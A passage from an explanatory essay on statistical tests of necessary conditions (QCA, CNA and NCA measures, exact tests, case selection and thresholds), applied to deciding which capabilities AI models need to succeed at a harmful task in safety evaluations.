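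The models that met both extra thresholds were correct far more often than the others. Nearly all of them were correct when the sufficiency threshold wasn't much lower than prevalence. The other models became less accurate once prevalence rose above that threshold, because almost any condition then passes as sufficient. But few searches produced any model that met the extra thresholds, and many correct models failed to meet them, so De Souter doesn't recommend discarding every model that falls short. Part of the advantage may come from simplicity. In many settings, the models that passed made fewer than half as many causal claims as the others, so they had fewer chances to be wrong.

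This evidence is rather indirect for negative predictive value. De Souter applied both extra thresholds together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Accuracy depended heavily on the standard sufficiency threshold but hardly at all on the standard necessity threshold. She also left out rare outcomes. Five of the panel's 20 models succeed, so prevalence is 0.25, far below the lowest level she tried.

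### How often an unrelated capability would pass

If a condition is unrelated to the outcome, its expected consistency is the share of all cases that have it. De Souter and Baumgartner (2025) give the example of surnames in *New sufficiency and necessity measures for model building with Coincidence Analysis*. Most English surnames have fewer than ten characters, so nearly all people who describe themselves as competent at work have short surnames, which makes a short surname look almost perfectly necessary for competence.

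A test of independence shows how surprising a high score would be if the condition were unrelated to the outcome. Braumoeller and Goertz proposed such a test in 2000. They call a necessary condition trivial if the data don't allow us to reject the hypothesis that condition and outcome are independent. They used a chi-squared test, which compares the counts in the four cells with those expected under independence. The chi-squared test is an approximation and works poorly when the counts are small.

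Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting combinations, and *Analysis of necessity* applies it to literacy in the interwar data. Thirteen of the 18 countries were literate, and democracy survived in eight of the 18. There are 43,758 ways to choose eight countries out of 18, and in 1,287 of them all eight are literate. If survival were unrelated to literacy and every choice were equally likely, the probability that all eight surviving democracies would be literate is 1,287/43,758, or 0.029.

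The textbook reports a p-value of 0.036 because its test is two-sided and also counts results in the opposite direction that are at least as improbable. The only such result is that all five illiterate countries keep their democracies, which has a probability of 0.0065. Duşa concludes that literacy is not trivial. The evidence is stronger for development, because only ten countries were developed and the probability that all eight survivors would be among them is 0.001.

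The same method works for the panel of 20 models. There are 15,504 ways to choose the five that succeed.

| Capability | Models with it | Ways to choose all five successes from them | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15,504 | 1 |
| B | 19 | 11,628 | 0.75 |
| C | 8 | 56 | 0.0036 |

An unrelated capability as common as B would get a perfect score three times out of four, because it fails only if the single model without it is among the five successes. That probability drops below 5 percent only if at least nine of the 20 models lack the capability.

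These probabilities also distinguish panels that coverage and RoN can't. On the panel where 19 models have the capability and succeed while the last one lacks it and fails, the perfect scores would arise by chance with probability 1/20, or 0.05. If two models lack the capability and fail while the other 18 have it and succeed, the scores are also perfect, but the probability is 1/190, or about 0.005.

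Duşa writes that a necessary condition with no counterexamples is trivial only if cell b is also empty. This is true if "trivial" means that the condition and the outcome are exactly independent in the data. A significance test is harder to pass, and B fails it even though cell b contains one model. B may still be related to success, but with only one model lacking B, the test had little chance of detecting a relationship.

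The probability of 0.0036 for C applies to a capability the evaluator chose in advance. If the evaluator instead checks 100 unrelated capabilities, each present in eight models, and they vary independently of each other, there is roughly a 30 percent chance that at least one will get a perfect score. Capabilities usually don't vary independently, since strong models tend to have many that weak ones lack. A low probability also doesn't prove necessity, because condition and outcome can be strongly associated despite many counterexamples. The test of independence is therefore useful only for a condition that has already passed the necessity test.

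### A perfect score from one model

Negative predictive value doesn't help separate the three capabilities. It is undefined for A, because no model lacks A (0/0), and it is 1 for both B (1/1) and C (12/12). Whenever cell a is empty and at least one case lacks the condition, consistency and negative predictive value are both 1. Negative predictive value adds information only when the condition has counterexamples, as it did in the two companies.

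For a capability without counterexamples, an evaluator should therefore check how many of the tested models lack it. One failure by a model without B is weak evidence about other models without B. Even if 95 percent of them could do the task, there would be a 5 percent chance that the one tested would fail. By the same 5 percent standard, 12 failures out of 12 lower the upper limit on the share that could succeed from 95 percent to 22 percent, and 100 out of 100 lower it to 3 percent. These limits assume that the tested models are a random sample of the models the evaluator cares about, which is optimistic if many of them come from the same few developers.

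Negative predictive value is also too lenient when the outcome is rare. De Souter and Baumgartner show that its expected value for an unrelated condition is the share of cases without the outcome. That share is 0.75 on the panel of 20 and would be 0.95 if only one model had succeeded. When hardly any model can do the harmful task, the lack of almost any one capability will seem to predict safety.

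To correct for this, they give counterexamples a weight that depends on prevalence:

adjusted negative predictive value = b / (b + w × a)

Here w is the number of cases without the outcome divided by the number with it. An unrelated condition now has an expected score of 0.5, whatever the prevalence. Λ scores 0.10 and Φ scores 0.85.

In a second simulation, De Souter and Baumgartner used the new measures to build causal models from the start, whereas De Souter had used hers only to select among finished models. The simulation covered 1,000 causal structures, with prevalence from 0.1 to 0.9, and they rated the results on correctness, completeness and how often CNA returned no model. The adjusted negative predictive value, paired with a similar measure for sufficiency, scored 0.57 overall, compared with 0.46 for the standard measures. The gain came mostly from very common and very rare outcomes,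 and all the measures did roughly equally well at a prevalence of about 0.5. The University of Bergen (2025) announced that version 4.0.0 of the CNA software offers the new measures.

The adjustment doesn't solve the evaluator's problem, though. The weight multiplies a, so it has no effect when a is zero. A's score remains undefined, and B and C both still score 1. The simulation also varied only how common the outcome was, whereas a capability like A is trivial because the *condition* is common. De Souter and Baumgartner leave varying how common the conditions are to later studies.

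### When RoN and negative predictive value disagree

Schneider and Wagemann write that a condition present in most cases automatically passes the necessity test because it is so common. De Souter claims only that it may pass for this reason. A common condition can also pass because it really is necessary, and she objects that RoN will be low either way.

Suppose 180 of the 200 models in a panel have some capability. Ninety of those succeed at the harmful task, and all 20 models without the capability fail. RoN is 20/110, or 0.18, so an evaluator using Schneider's cut-off of 0.5 would reject the condition. But the negative predictive value is 1, based on 20 models. An unrelated capability this common would reach that value only about three times in a million, so the evidence that this one is connected to success is very strong, even though nearly every model has it.

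The two scores can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose that Λ had only one unmotivated employee with a match instead of 100. Consistency would still be 0.91, coverage would rise to 0.99 and RoN to 0.92. All three would suggest that a match is an important necessary condition. But 10 of the 11 employees without a match would be motivated, so negative predictive value would still be 0.09. The other scores are high because nearly everyone in this company has a match and nearly everyone is motivated. An unrelated condition as common as a match would do at least as well about 19 percent of the time.

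RoN behaves this way because it depends on cell d, which holds the exceptions to *sufficiency*. When necessity has no counterexamples, RoN equals specificity, the share of harmless models that a check for the capability would clear. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared models that are harmless.

On the panel of 200, the check wouldn't clear any model that succeeded at the harmful task. It would clear only 20 of the 110 models that failed, so the evaluator would have to examine the other 90 in some other way. If the employees of the altered Λ were models, and being motivated meant succeeding at the harmful task, the check would clear 11 models, ten of them dangerous.

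## Air and fire: how the choice of cases changes the result

RoN and the chance of an unrelated pass both depend on which cases the analyst counts. *Analysis of necessity* shows how much this can matter with a made-up table about air and fire. The table has 125 places with air, five of them on fire, and 25 failed attempts to start a fire without oxygen. Air passes the necessity test, but its coverage is only 0.04 because most places with air are not on fire.

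Duşa then points out that cell b could be far larger than 25, because most of the universe has neither oxygen nor fire. Counting all of it would put an almost infinite number of cases in b. The last row of the table below stops at 10,000. The first row shows the result for only ordinary places on Earth, which all have air.

| Cases counted | a | b | c | d | Coverage | RoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
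| Ordinary places on Earth | 0 | 0 | 5 | 120 | 0.04 | 0 |
| The same, plus 25 attempts without oxygen | 0 | 25 | 5 | 120 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| The same, with b raised to 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 5 | 120 | 0.04 | 0.99 |

Consistency is 1 in every row, and coverage stays the same because it doesn't depend on b. RoN rises from its lowest possible score to almost its highest.

Duşa concludes that, contrary to common sense, air is a non-trivial condition of fire, but an irrelevant one because there is so much air without fire. However, the first row supports common sense just as well as the last row supports Duşa, and the chemistry of fire is the same in both. Oxygen can't help an investigator explain why one warehouse burned down and its neighbour didn't, since both buildings had it. But an archive can prevent fires by keeping the oxygen in its storerooms low. So it makes little sense to call air, or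 any other condition, trivial or non-trivial except within a particular set of cases.

### The possibility principle

The 10,000 places in space are also poor evidence that fire needs air. Nobody tried to light anything there, and most of space has no fuel, so there would have been no fire with or without air. Presumably, somebody supplied fuel and a spark in the 25 attempts, and only the oxygen was missing. RoN and a test of independence both give an empty patch of space the same weight as one of these attempts. With only the 25 attempts in cell b, an unrelated condition as common as air would get a perfect score 40 percent of the time. With 10,000 cases in b, and no new experiments, it would do so about three times in ten billion.

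Political scientists have the same problem with rare events. The United States had no social revolution in 1900, but it would be odd to count this as support for a theory of revolutions. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to use only those negative cases in which the outcome was possible. (A negative case is one without the outcome.)

Mahoney and Goertz explain part of the reasoning in *A Tale of Two Cultures* (2006). Cases without the outcome or any of its supposed causes are so numerous and ill-defined that it is hard to select a few for close study. These cases also do little to test a theory. Suppose the theory is that two causes together produce a revolution. A country with both causes and no revolution counts against the theory, and a country with only one cause can show that this cause isn't enough by itself. A country with neither cause adds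 much less, and Mahoney and Goertz argue that a revolution was not possible in most such countries. They accept that statisticians have good reason to include these cases when estimating average effects, because more variation makes the estimates more precise.

In *Analytic Induction for Social Research*, Ragin (2023) argues that statisticians should worry about irrelevant cases too. He uses the example of research on mass protests against austerity measures that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) demanded from indebted countries. The countries with protests are easy to list, but the comparison group could be all less developed countries, only those with high debts, or only those on which the IMF imposed severe conditions. Each narrower definition leaves fewer cases, so researchers who need statistically significant results tend to choose a broad one. Ragin warns that this adds countries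 that were never plausible candidates for a protest. These countries usually score low on both the supposed causes and the outcome, so they strengthen the correlation and make it look more certain than it is.

*Appendix F*, which explains the choice of negative cases in a study of economic nationalism and geopolitical competition, attributes to Mahoney and Goertz the opposite concern, that irrelevant cases make a real relationship look weaker. Irrelevant cases can have either effect, depending on whether they have the condition. Places in space lack air, so they go in cell b and raise RoN. Places that have air but no fuel go in cell d, where they lower both RoN and coverage. If 110 of the 120 places in d had no fuel or no spark, leaving out those 110 would raise the coverage of air from 0.04 to 0.33 and its RoN from 0.17 to 0.71.

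A researcher can't tell where an outcome was possible without already knowing something about its causes. For graded data, Mahoney and Goertz have the researcher set a threshold for each supposed cause, often above the middle of the scale, so that every included case clearly has at least one cause. *Appendix F* objects that these thresholds are subjective and may remove informative cases. It tests the median of each variable as the threshold, then the average, and either way only a negligible number of cases drop out, though a higher threshold might have excluded cases that mattered.

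The problem is worse for a test of necessity. If fire needs air, then fire is impossible wherever there is no air. A researcher who applied the principle literally would have to throw out the 25 attempts too, leaving b empty, and every necessary condition would look trivial. To avoid this, we can judge possibility by the *other* conditions. By that standard, fire was possible wherever there was fuel and a spark, so we keep the 25 attempts and drop the empty space. But this works only because we already know that fires need fuel and a spark. An evaluator often doesn't know what else a harmful task requires.

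Where the outcome was possible in this sense, even one negative case can be worth studying closely. Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, argues that researchers who combine QCA with case studies are too quick to dismiss cases that have neither the outcome nor the combination of conditions thought to produce it. In one of his examples, from the sociologist Theda Skocpol, Japan's Meiji Restoration led to a political crisis similar to the one in France before its revolution, but no revolution followed. Skocpol argues that reforms met less resistance in Japan because it had a bureaucratic state and no powerful landed upper class. Mikkelsen writes about sufficient conditions, but the argument also applies to necessary ones. We learn more about whether fire needs air from one carefully observed attempt to light a match without oxygen than from any number of empty places.

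### The same causes in different proportions

The choice of cases can change the result even if every case is relevant. Cooper and Glaesser (2015), in *Analysing necessity and sufficiency with Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, invented populations in which the causes worked the same way and only the number of each type of case differed.

In their first example, people reach a career goal if and only if they have high cognitive ability. Membership of the dominant ethnic group makes no difference. A researcher who doesn't know this collects data only on ethnic group. In one dataset, 16 of the 33 successful people belong to the dominant group, so membership has a necessity consistency of 0.48 and fails the test. In another, 48 of the 53 successful people belong to it, so membership passes with 0.91.

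The mistake in the second dataset doesn't show in coverage or RoN, which are 0.92 and 0.71 and would normally be reassuring. Negative predictive value is only 0.5, because five of the ten people outside the dominant group succeeded. An evaluator who relied on consistency alone would make the same mistake if most of the models with the capability that matters happened to come from one developer.

Cooper and Glaesser's second example is about whether babies need adequately nourished mothers to be healthy. In both of their invented societies, over 99 percent of babies with adequately nourished mothers are healthy, compared with about 8 percent of the other babies. Malnourishment is common in Society D and very rare in Society E.

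| Society | a: healthy, mother malnourished | b: unhealthy, mother malnourished | c: healthy, mother nourished | d: unhealthy, mother nourished | Consistency | Coverage | RoN | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 100 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 25 | 0.968 | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.923 |
| E | 1 | 12 | 3,000 | 25 | 0.9997 | 0.992 | 0.342 | 0.923 |

Nourishment is highly relevant in D and rather trivial in E as measured by RoN, although its effect on any individual baby is the same in both. Coverage and negative predictive value don't change, because neither depends on how many mothers are nourished or malnourished. Coverage is calculated only from the babies of nourished mothers, and negative predictive value only from the babies of malnourished ones.

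This stability depends on how the extra cases get into the data. If a researcher adds cases because they lack the *outcome*, coverage and negative predictive value can change even when the condition is equally common among the new failures and the old ones. De Souter gives the example of a prediction model that correctly identifies 90 percent of cases with an outcome and 90 percent of cases without it. If the outcome occurs in only 10 percent of cases, about 99 percent of the model's negative predictions are right, but only half of its positive predictions are. If half of all cases had the outcome, both figures would be 90 percent.

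Cooper and Glaesser calculate what would happen if every malnourished mother became adequately nourished and her baby had the same chance of good health as babies of adequately nourished mothers. The number of unhealthy babies would fall by 97 percent in Society D and by 32 percent in Society E. RoN therefore reflects a difference that matters to a government estimating how much a nutrition programme could achieve, and Cooper and Glaesser don't conclude that it is wrong about E. But a researcher who had data only from E might dismiss nourishment as trivial, even though about a third of the unhealthy babies there could have been healthy.

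Cooper and Glaesser suggest separating the two questions. A researcher first lists each combination of conditions once, however many cases it has, and records whether it usually leads to the outcome. Nourishment comes out as necessary in both societies. In the career example, membership of the dominant group appears in only one of the two combinations that lead to success, so its consistency is 0.5 in every dataset. The researcher then uses RoN, coverage and similar measures to see how much the condition matters in a given population. Cooper and Glaesser expect the first step to appeal to realists, who want to know what the underlying causes do. More empiricist researchers may prefer a measure of necessity that reflects the population as it is.

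The first step requires enough cases of each combination to justify listing it. It also requires the right conditions, so the researcher who never measured cognitive ability would still be misled. But listing each combination once helps an evaluator, because 20 nearly identical models would add one entry to the list instead of 20 cases to cell b.

### Old models and frontier-only panels

Suppose the evaluator of the 20 models adds 20 old ones, which lack all three capabilities and fail at the task, as everyone expected. Another evaluator tests only the eight models that have C, all of which also have A and B. The table gives each capability's RoN and, in brackets, the chance that an equally common but unrelated capability would get a perfect score.

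| Capability | Eight models with C | 20 current models | 20 current and 20 old models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0.57 (0.024) |
| B | 0 (1) | 0.07 (0.75) | 0.60 (0.018) |
| C | 0 (1) | 0.80 (0.0036) | 0.91 (0.00009) |

Adding the old models to the panel makes B look like a relevant necessary condition with statistically significant support. Its RoN rises from 0.07 to 0.60, which meets both cut-offs that Schneider and Duşa use, and the chance of an unrelated pass falls from 0.75 to 0.018. But the evaluator has learned nothing new about what separates current models, because there is still only one current model without B.

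The change in A's scores is even more striking, since every current model has A, so it can't explain why some of them fail. Any other feature that all the current models have and all the old ones lack would get the same scores. If all the current models can process images and none of the old ones can, image processing will appear to be necessary for the harm. The old models show that something relevant probably changed between the two generations, but not which change it was.

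Coverage doesn't change, because the old models are all in cell b. An evaluator who sees RoN rise sharply while coverage stays exactly the same should check where the new cases came from.

The misleading significance comes from treating all 40 models as equally likely to succeed if the capability is unrelated to the harm. Nobody believed this about the old models. A better test keeps the number of successes in each generation fixed and assumes that the five successes could have fallen on any of the *current* models. The chance for B is then 0.75 again, and the chance for A is 1. The old models don't affect the calculation because none of them succeeded.

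This correction has roughly the same effect as applying the possibility principle, but the evaluator doesn't have to decide in advance which capabilities the task needs. The evaluator still needs a sensible way to group the models. Grouping by release date is crude because a small new model may be weaker than a large old one. An evaluator who tries several groupings could also pick whichever gives the preferred result.

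The panel of eight has the opposite problem. C is the only one of the three capabilities with good evidence behind it, but on this panel it has a RoN of 0 and looks exactly like A. If C is necessary among all 20 models, it is still necessary among these eight, because, as Mahoney and Goertz point out, a necessary cause in a population must also be necessary in every subset of it. But the smaller panel leaves out the evidence for this, which is the 12 models that lacked C and failed. An evaluator who saw only these results might dismiss C as trivial and stop monitoring it, then fail to notice when a weaker model acquires it.

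A capability that is necessary on a small panel may not be necessary on a larger one, because an added model could succeed without it. This is a reason to include unusual models, such as narrow models for biological design, even if they make the comparison less tidy.

### Which panel answers which question

To find out what separates current models, an evaluator should compare a panel of them broad enough that several lack each capability of interest. The 20 models meet this requirement for C but not for A or B. Adding old models doesn't help, because they differ from the current ones in too many ways.

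A panel of only the eight strongest models can help find what else models need to succeed, such as whatever the three that failed despite having C were missing. The 12 models without C help little with this, since lacking C may have been enough to make them fail. But the panel of eight can't show whether C matters, because all eight have it.

To test whether a task requires a capability, an evaluator needs models that lack it but have everything else the task needs. These models correspond to the 25 attempts to start a fire without oxygen. There may be none among released models, because capabilities tend to improve together. An evaluator could sometimes create one by disabling part of a strong model's system, such as its ability to run code. Removing a tool is easier than removing a skill the model learned in training, and removing a skill may damage other abilities the task needs.

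Sometimes the old models belong on the panel. Suppose the operator of a website that hosts thousands of downloadable models, many of them old and weak, wants a quick check to decide which ones need a full safety evaluation. If the panel of 40 resembles what the website hosts, then B's RoN of 0.60 is the right number to use. Checking for B would clear 21 of the 35 models that failed at the task. A developer deciding whether to release its next frontier model should use the score of 0.07 instead, because the new model will almost certainly have B.

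## Sales staff: raising the required level of a common trait

Adding old models to the panel made capability A look relevant but revealed nothing about the current ones. An evaluator who wants to know whether A matters among the 20 current models can instead measure how much of it each model has. If A is the ability to follow written instructions, all 20 have it, but some might fail after 10 steps while others can follow 50. If only some models can follow at least 30 steps, the evaluator can check whether any model that can't do so succeeded at the harmful task.

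Jan Dul, a management researcher at Erasmus University Rotterdam, developed Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA), a method for studying such requirements. He distinguishes necessity "in kind" ("ambition is necessary for sales performance") from necessity "in degree" ("a performance of 4 requires an ambition of at least 33"). In *Necessary Condition Analysis (NCA)*, Dul (2026) dates the method to a 2016 article and reports that hundreds of articles have applied it since.

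### The empty corner

One example in *Data analysis*, a chapter of an online book that Dul updated from 2021 to 2026, uses data on 108 sales representatives at a large American food manufacturer. The data include their sales performance and their scores on a personality test, which measured traits such as ambition and sociability. Nearly everybody has some ambition, so it would make little sense to ask which representatives have it.

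A researcher using NCA plots each person as a point, with ambition on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis. If high performance requires ambition, the upper-left corner should be empty, because a point there would represent someone who sells a lot with little ambition. This corner is the graded version of cell a.

The researcher then draws a ceiling line, which separates the empty corner from the points. In the step version, the line's height at each level of ambition is the highest performance reached by anyone with that much ambition or less, so no point can lie above it. The straight version is a trend line through the points that define the steps, and it usually leaves a few points above it. Dul suggests the step version when the scores have only a few levels or the border is irregular, and the straight version when the scores have many levels and the border looks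 straight.

The effect size, d, is the share of the plot that the empty corner takes up:

d = empty area above the ceiling line / total area in which points could lie

The total area is normally the rectangle bounded by the lowest and highest observed scores on each axis. By Dul's rough benchmarks, a d below 0.1 is small and a d of 0.5 or more is very large.

A corner can also be empty by chance, especially if few people have low ambition or few perform well. NCA checks this with a permutation test. The software repeatedly shuffles the ambition scores among the staff, redraws the ceiling line and recalculates d. The p-value is the share of arrangements in which d is at least as large as in the real data. With four people, there are 24 possible arrangements, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042, and no smaller sample can get below 0.05. With twenty people, there are more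 than two quintillion, so the software uses a random selection of, for example, 10,000. If the outcome is yes or no, the permutation test tests the same hypothesis as the exact tests on the panel of 20 models.

Dul accepts a condition as necessary if d is at least 0.1, the p-value is no higher than 0.05 and there is a theoretical reason for the requirement.

### What top performance requires

Ambition and sociability both met these criteria. Dul uses the ceiling line to find how much of each trait a given level of performance requires, and lists the results in a bottleneck table. The scores below are percentages of the range between the lowest and highest observed values.

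| Performance | Ambition required | Sociability required |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | None | None |
| 70 | 29.4 | 23.2 |
| 100 | 66.8 | 98.4 |

Performance at levels 50 and 60 requires some ambition but no particular level of sociability. At the top level, 68 of the 108 staff (63 percent) have too little ambition and 106 (98 percent) have too little sociability.

These shares show which trait is the main bottleneck better than the required scores do. An ambition score of 66.8 could be ordinary or rare, whereas counting the people who fall short puts both traits on the same scale. Forty people have enough ambition for the top level, but at least 38 of them lack the required sociability. Only two people have enough sociability, so a lack of ambition alone can hold back at most two. If the company trained its staff only in ambition, almost nobody would meet both requirements. Training in sociability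 could bring at least 38 people up to both requirements, though that wouldn't guarantee that they reach the top level.

The ranking depends on the level of performance. On the original scale, which runs from 0 to 5.5, four people have too little ambition to reach a performance of 3, and nobody has too little sociability. The bottleneck can also differ from person to person. Dul describes somebody with a performance of 4, an ambition of 65 and a sociability of 59. A performance of 5 requires an ambition of 55, which this person already has, but the ceiling line implies that it also requires a sociability of about 75.

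However, the figure of 98.4 rests on little evidence. If it is right, at most two of the 108 can have reached the top level, and one very successful but reserved salesperson would have lowered the figure.

### When most cases already have enough

The ceiling line usually reaches the top of the plot before it reaches the right-hand edge. Beyond that point, in a zone Dul calls the condition inefficiency, no observed level of the outcome requires more of the condition. For ambition, the zone begins at 66.8 and contains about 40 of the 108 people. For sociability, it begins at 98.4 and contains at most two.

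According to *Data analysis*, a necessary condition "could be considered as 'trivial'" when most cases are in this zone, because most have then met the requirement. By this standard, neither trait is trivial for top performance. The definition resembles the earlier one based on an almost empty cell b, except that the researcher can now ask about any level of the condition.

The share of people who fall short is also closely related to Relevance of Necessity (RoN), the index that is near 0 when almost every case has the condition. In terms of the four cells, the share is (a + b)/(a + b + c + d), and RoN is the same fraction without c in the denominator. The two are therefore nearly equal when few cases reach the outcome.

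The effect size depends on the area of the empty corner, not on how many people the requirement holds back, so it doesn't measure triviality. Another example in *Data analysis* concerns the attitudes that 174 e-reader users must have before they use the device several times a day. Of the five attitudes in the analysis, emotional value had the largest effect size, 0.33, but it was the most trivial requirement, since only ten people (6 percent) fell short of the required level. All ten also fell short on another attitude, so raising emotional value alone would not have brought anyone up to all five requirements. Perceived usefulness had a smaller effect size, 0.24, but 82 people (47 percent) fell short.

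### Capability A as a matter of degree

On the panel of 20 models, A had a RoN of 0 because every model had it. Suppose the evaluator now tests how well the models follow instructions, and each gets a different score. The lowest-scoring of the five successful models ranks seventh overall. If the evaluator sets the required level at that model's score, seven models reach it and 13 don't. Cell a is still 0, but b is now 13, c is 5 and d is 2.

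Coverage, the share of models with the condition that succeed, rises from 0.25 to 0.71 (5/7), and RoN rises from 0 to 0.87 (13/15). Both are slightly higher than the scores for capability C, which only eight models had. An evaluator could clear 13 of the 15 models that failed the task by checking for the required level of A, whereas checking whether a model has A at all would clear none.

This works only if the successful models score near the top. The table shows what happens if the weakest of them ranks lower. The last column gives the chance that a score unrelated to success would do at least as well.

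| Rank of the weakest successful model | Coverage | RoN | Chance for an unrelated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 12th | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| 15th | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 18th | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| 20th | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

The last row has the same scores as the original yes-or-no version of A. Measuring a capability by degree gives the evaluator a chance to find out whether it is relevant, but doesn't guarantee that it is.

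Raising the required level is the opposite of the mistake in the earlier "cyber capability" example, where a broader definition let almost every model qualify. It may also change what the evaluator measures. Following 50 steps without an error probably takes planning and a good memory for earlier steps, so the requirement may no longer mainly test instruction following.

### Choosing the level after seeing the results

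The evaluator set the required level at the lowest score among the successful models. Any capability would pass the necessity test this way, because no successful model can score below that level. The perfect consistency is therefore not evidence that the capability is necessary.

The chances in the table are still valid because they allow for this choice. They show how often the weakest of five randomly chosen models would rank that high, wherever the cut then fell. NCA's permutation test also allows for this choice, by redrawing the ceiling line after every shuffle. But neither allows for an evaluator who tries several tests of A, or several definitions of success, and reports the combination that looks best.

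Researchers often can't use theory to set the level in advance. *Theory*, another chapter of Dul's online book, notes that an NCA hypothesis usually claims only that X is necessary for Y, without giving a level. The reasons to think sales work requires ambition don't explain why the required level would be 66.8. So even a researcher who states the hypothesis before seeing the data will normally take the level from the data.

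A level taken from the data is also likely to be too high for a safety threshold. If a sixth successful model comes from the same population as the first five, it has a one in six chance of scoring lowest and falling below the threshold. Further successes can lower the required level but never raise it. An evaluator can leave a margin, for instance by setting the threshold at the tenth-ranked model's score, which would clear ten of the failing models instead of 13 and reduce RoN to 0.67. The evaluator should then keep the threshold fixed and test it on models that weren't used to set it.

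### How QCA sets thresholds

In QCA, researchers are supposed to use their knowledge of the subject to set thresholds before they test for necessity. An evaluator could do the same with A. If the harmful task has 30 steps, the evaluator could reasonably require that a model can follow 30 steps. If this level then separated the successful models from most of the others, that would be better evidence than if the level had been fitted to the results.

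Dul (2020), in *Comparing NCA and QCA*, finds that in large studies, especially in business research, QCA researchers often convert the scores with a standard formula instead. The usual formula pushes low scores towards 0 and high ones towards 1, which moves points into the upper-left corner and can hide an empty space there. *Data analysis* has an example about why customers become sceptical of companies' charitable activities. With the original scores, two of the motives that customers attributed to companies were necessary, with medium effect sizes. Conversion made both conditions look trivial, with effect sizes of 0.04 and 0.02 and nearly every case reaching the required level.

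QCA also always uses the diagonal of the plot, where the two scores are equal, as the line that the points must not cross. NCA draws the line along the edge of the data instead. Vis and Dul (2018) compared the two methods in *Analyzing Relationships of Necessity Not Just in Kind But Also in Degree*, using 76 cases from a study of high-tech exports. A large stock market had a consistency of 0.891, just too low to count as necessary in QCA. In NCA, it had a d of 0.23, with four cases above the straight ceiling line. Full membership in the set of strong exporters required a stock market score of 0.79, a membership of 0.8 required 0.52, and a membership of 0.4 required no minimum score.

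QCA gives a single answer for the whole range, so cases with moderate exports and very small stock markets can make the condition fail. An evaluator who cares only about serious harm would then lose useful information, because a capability might be required for the worst outcomes but not for minor ones.

QCA can also miss a requirement that is real but low, because it treats a condition as present only if the score is above 0.5. In a study of job security laws in Western Europe, no single condition passed QCA's necessity test, but Dul found that strong job security required a score of at least 0.29 for labour movement strength. In QCA, a score of 0.29 means the labour movement is more weak than strong, so it would be wrong to describe this result as "a strong labour movement is necessary".

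Because NCA can put the boundary almost anywhere, it will normally find more necessary conditions than QCA does, as Dul says. But some of the additional conditions will be due to chance or to the choice of line.

### Searching many capabilities

When an evaluator measures capabilities by degree, even a capability that every model has can be a candidate for a necessary condition. If the evaluator tests 100 capabilities whose scores are unrelated to success, about five will have a RoN above 0.5. If the scores are also independent of each other, there is about a 13 percent chance that at least one will do as well as A. Dul warns that exploratory studies can find many necessary conditions, including several that are trivial or have no theoretical meaning and that researchers could easily have spotted before the analysis.

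It is harder to tell which capabilities a task requires when they improve together. Strong models tend to score well on most tests, so the five successful models may be among the top seven for mathematics, translation and following instructions. The permutation test would then support a required level for each capability, even if the harmful task involves no mathematics.

*Data analysis* claims that this kind of confounding doesn't affect NCA, because adding or removing other variables doesn't change its results. In the sales data, leaving sociability out of an ordinary regression raises the estimated effect of ambition from 0.13 to 0.18, while NCA's result for ambition stays the same. But this only shows that NCA examines each condition separately. In Cooper and Glaesser's career example, membership of the dominant ethnic group passed the necessity test although only ability mattered, and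 analyzing each condition separately would not have corrected the mistake. ERIM's *NCA limitations*, a page from Erasmus University's management research institute, says more cautiously that NCA alone cannot prove causality.

To separate A from general strength, the evaluator would need models that are good at most things but poor at following instructions, just as testing whether fire needs oxygen requires attempts to light one without it.

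### One case can move the line

The ceiling line depends on the few cases at the edge, so one added case can move it far more than it would move the average of a large dataset. If one of the five successful models had ranked 15th for A instead of seventh, RoN would have dropped from 0.87 to 0.33, even with the other four still at the top. The chance of an unrelated score doing as well would have risen from about 0.001 to 0.19.

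Results from real data change less, but still noticeably. *Data analysis* tests whether an individualistic culture is necessary for innovation in 25 Western countries and finds a d of 0.58. Removing the United States lowers it to 0.52, while removing Finland and Sweden raises it to 0.67. In the e-reader data, 26 people lacked only perceived usefulness for the highest level of use. Removing a few outliers reduced this number to 11, and switching to the straight ceiling line reduced it to nine. Perceived usefulness remained a necessary condition throughout, so that conclusion was more stable than the count.

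ERIM advises researchers to remove an unusual case if it results from a measurement error they can't correct, or if it doesn't belong to the population the theory is about. Otherwise they should usually keep it. A model may score poorly on A simply because the evaluator gave it unclear prompts, and *Data analysis* accepts that NCA may be more vulnerable to measurement error than regression is. The evaluator should therefore retest a successful model with a surprisingly low score on A.

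If the low score is correct, the model has to stay in the data. Dul describes cases near the ceiling line as best practice because they achieve a lot with little of the condition. In a safety evaluation, these are the models that do the most harm with the least of the capability, and a threshold set without them would classify them as safe.

### When scores reach the top of the test

Requiring a higher level works only if the models' test scores differ enough. Suppose that 18 of the 20 models get full marks for following instructions, including the five that succeeded, while the other two score 60 and 40. The highest level the evaluator can require is full marks, which 18 models meet. RoN is then 2/15, or 0.13, the highest value any cut can give. Some of the 18 may be far better at following instructions than others, but the test can't measure the difference because they all have the maximum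 score.

NCA's effect size is badly misleading here. Every model with less than full marks failed, so the whole plot to the left of full marks is empty above the bottom edge, and d has its highest possible value, 1. The condition inefficiency doesn't reveal the problem either, because the required level is at the right-hand edge of the plot and the zone beyond it has no width. The problem is visible in the plot, where nearly all the models are at the right-hand edge, and in the permutation test, which gives a p-value of 0.55. If all 20 models had full marks, the plot would have no width and d would be undefined.

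Statistical analysis can't recover differences that the test didn't record. The evaluator needs a harder test of the same capability, just as evaluators of cyber skills have started using simulated attacks on whole networks.

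## Biology knowledge tests: when the harm has not been observed

A harder test can make models' scores differ again, but an evaluator also needs an outcome to compare the scores with. In the panels discussed so far, evaluators had that outcome because some models succeeded at the harmful task. Developers testing for biological weapons risk have no such successes to study and can't safely try to produce one, so much of their testing measures what a model knows.

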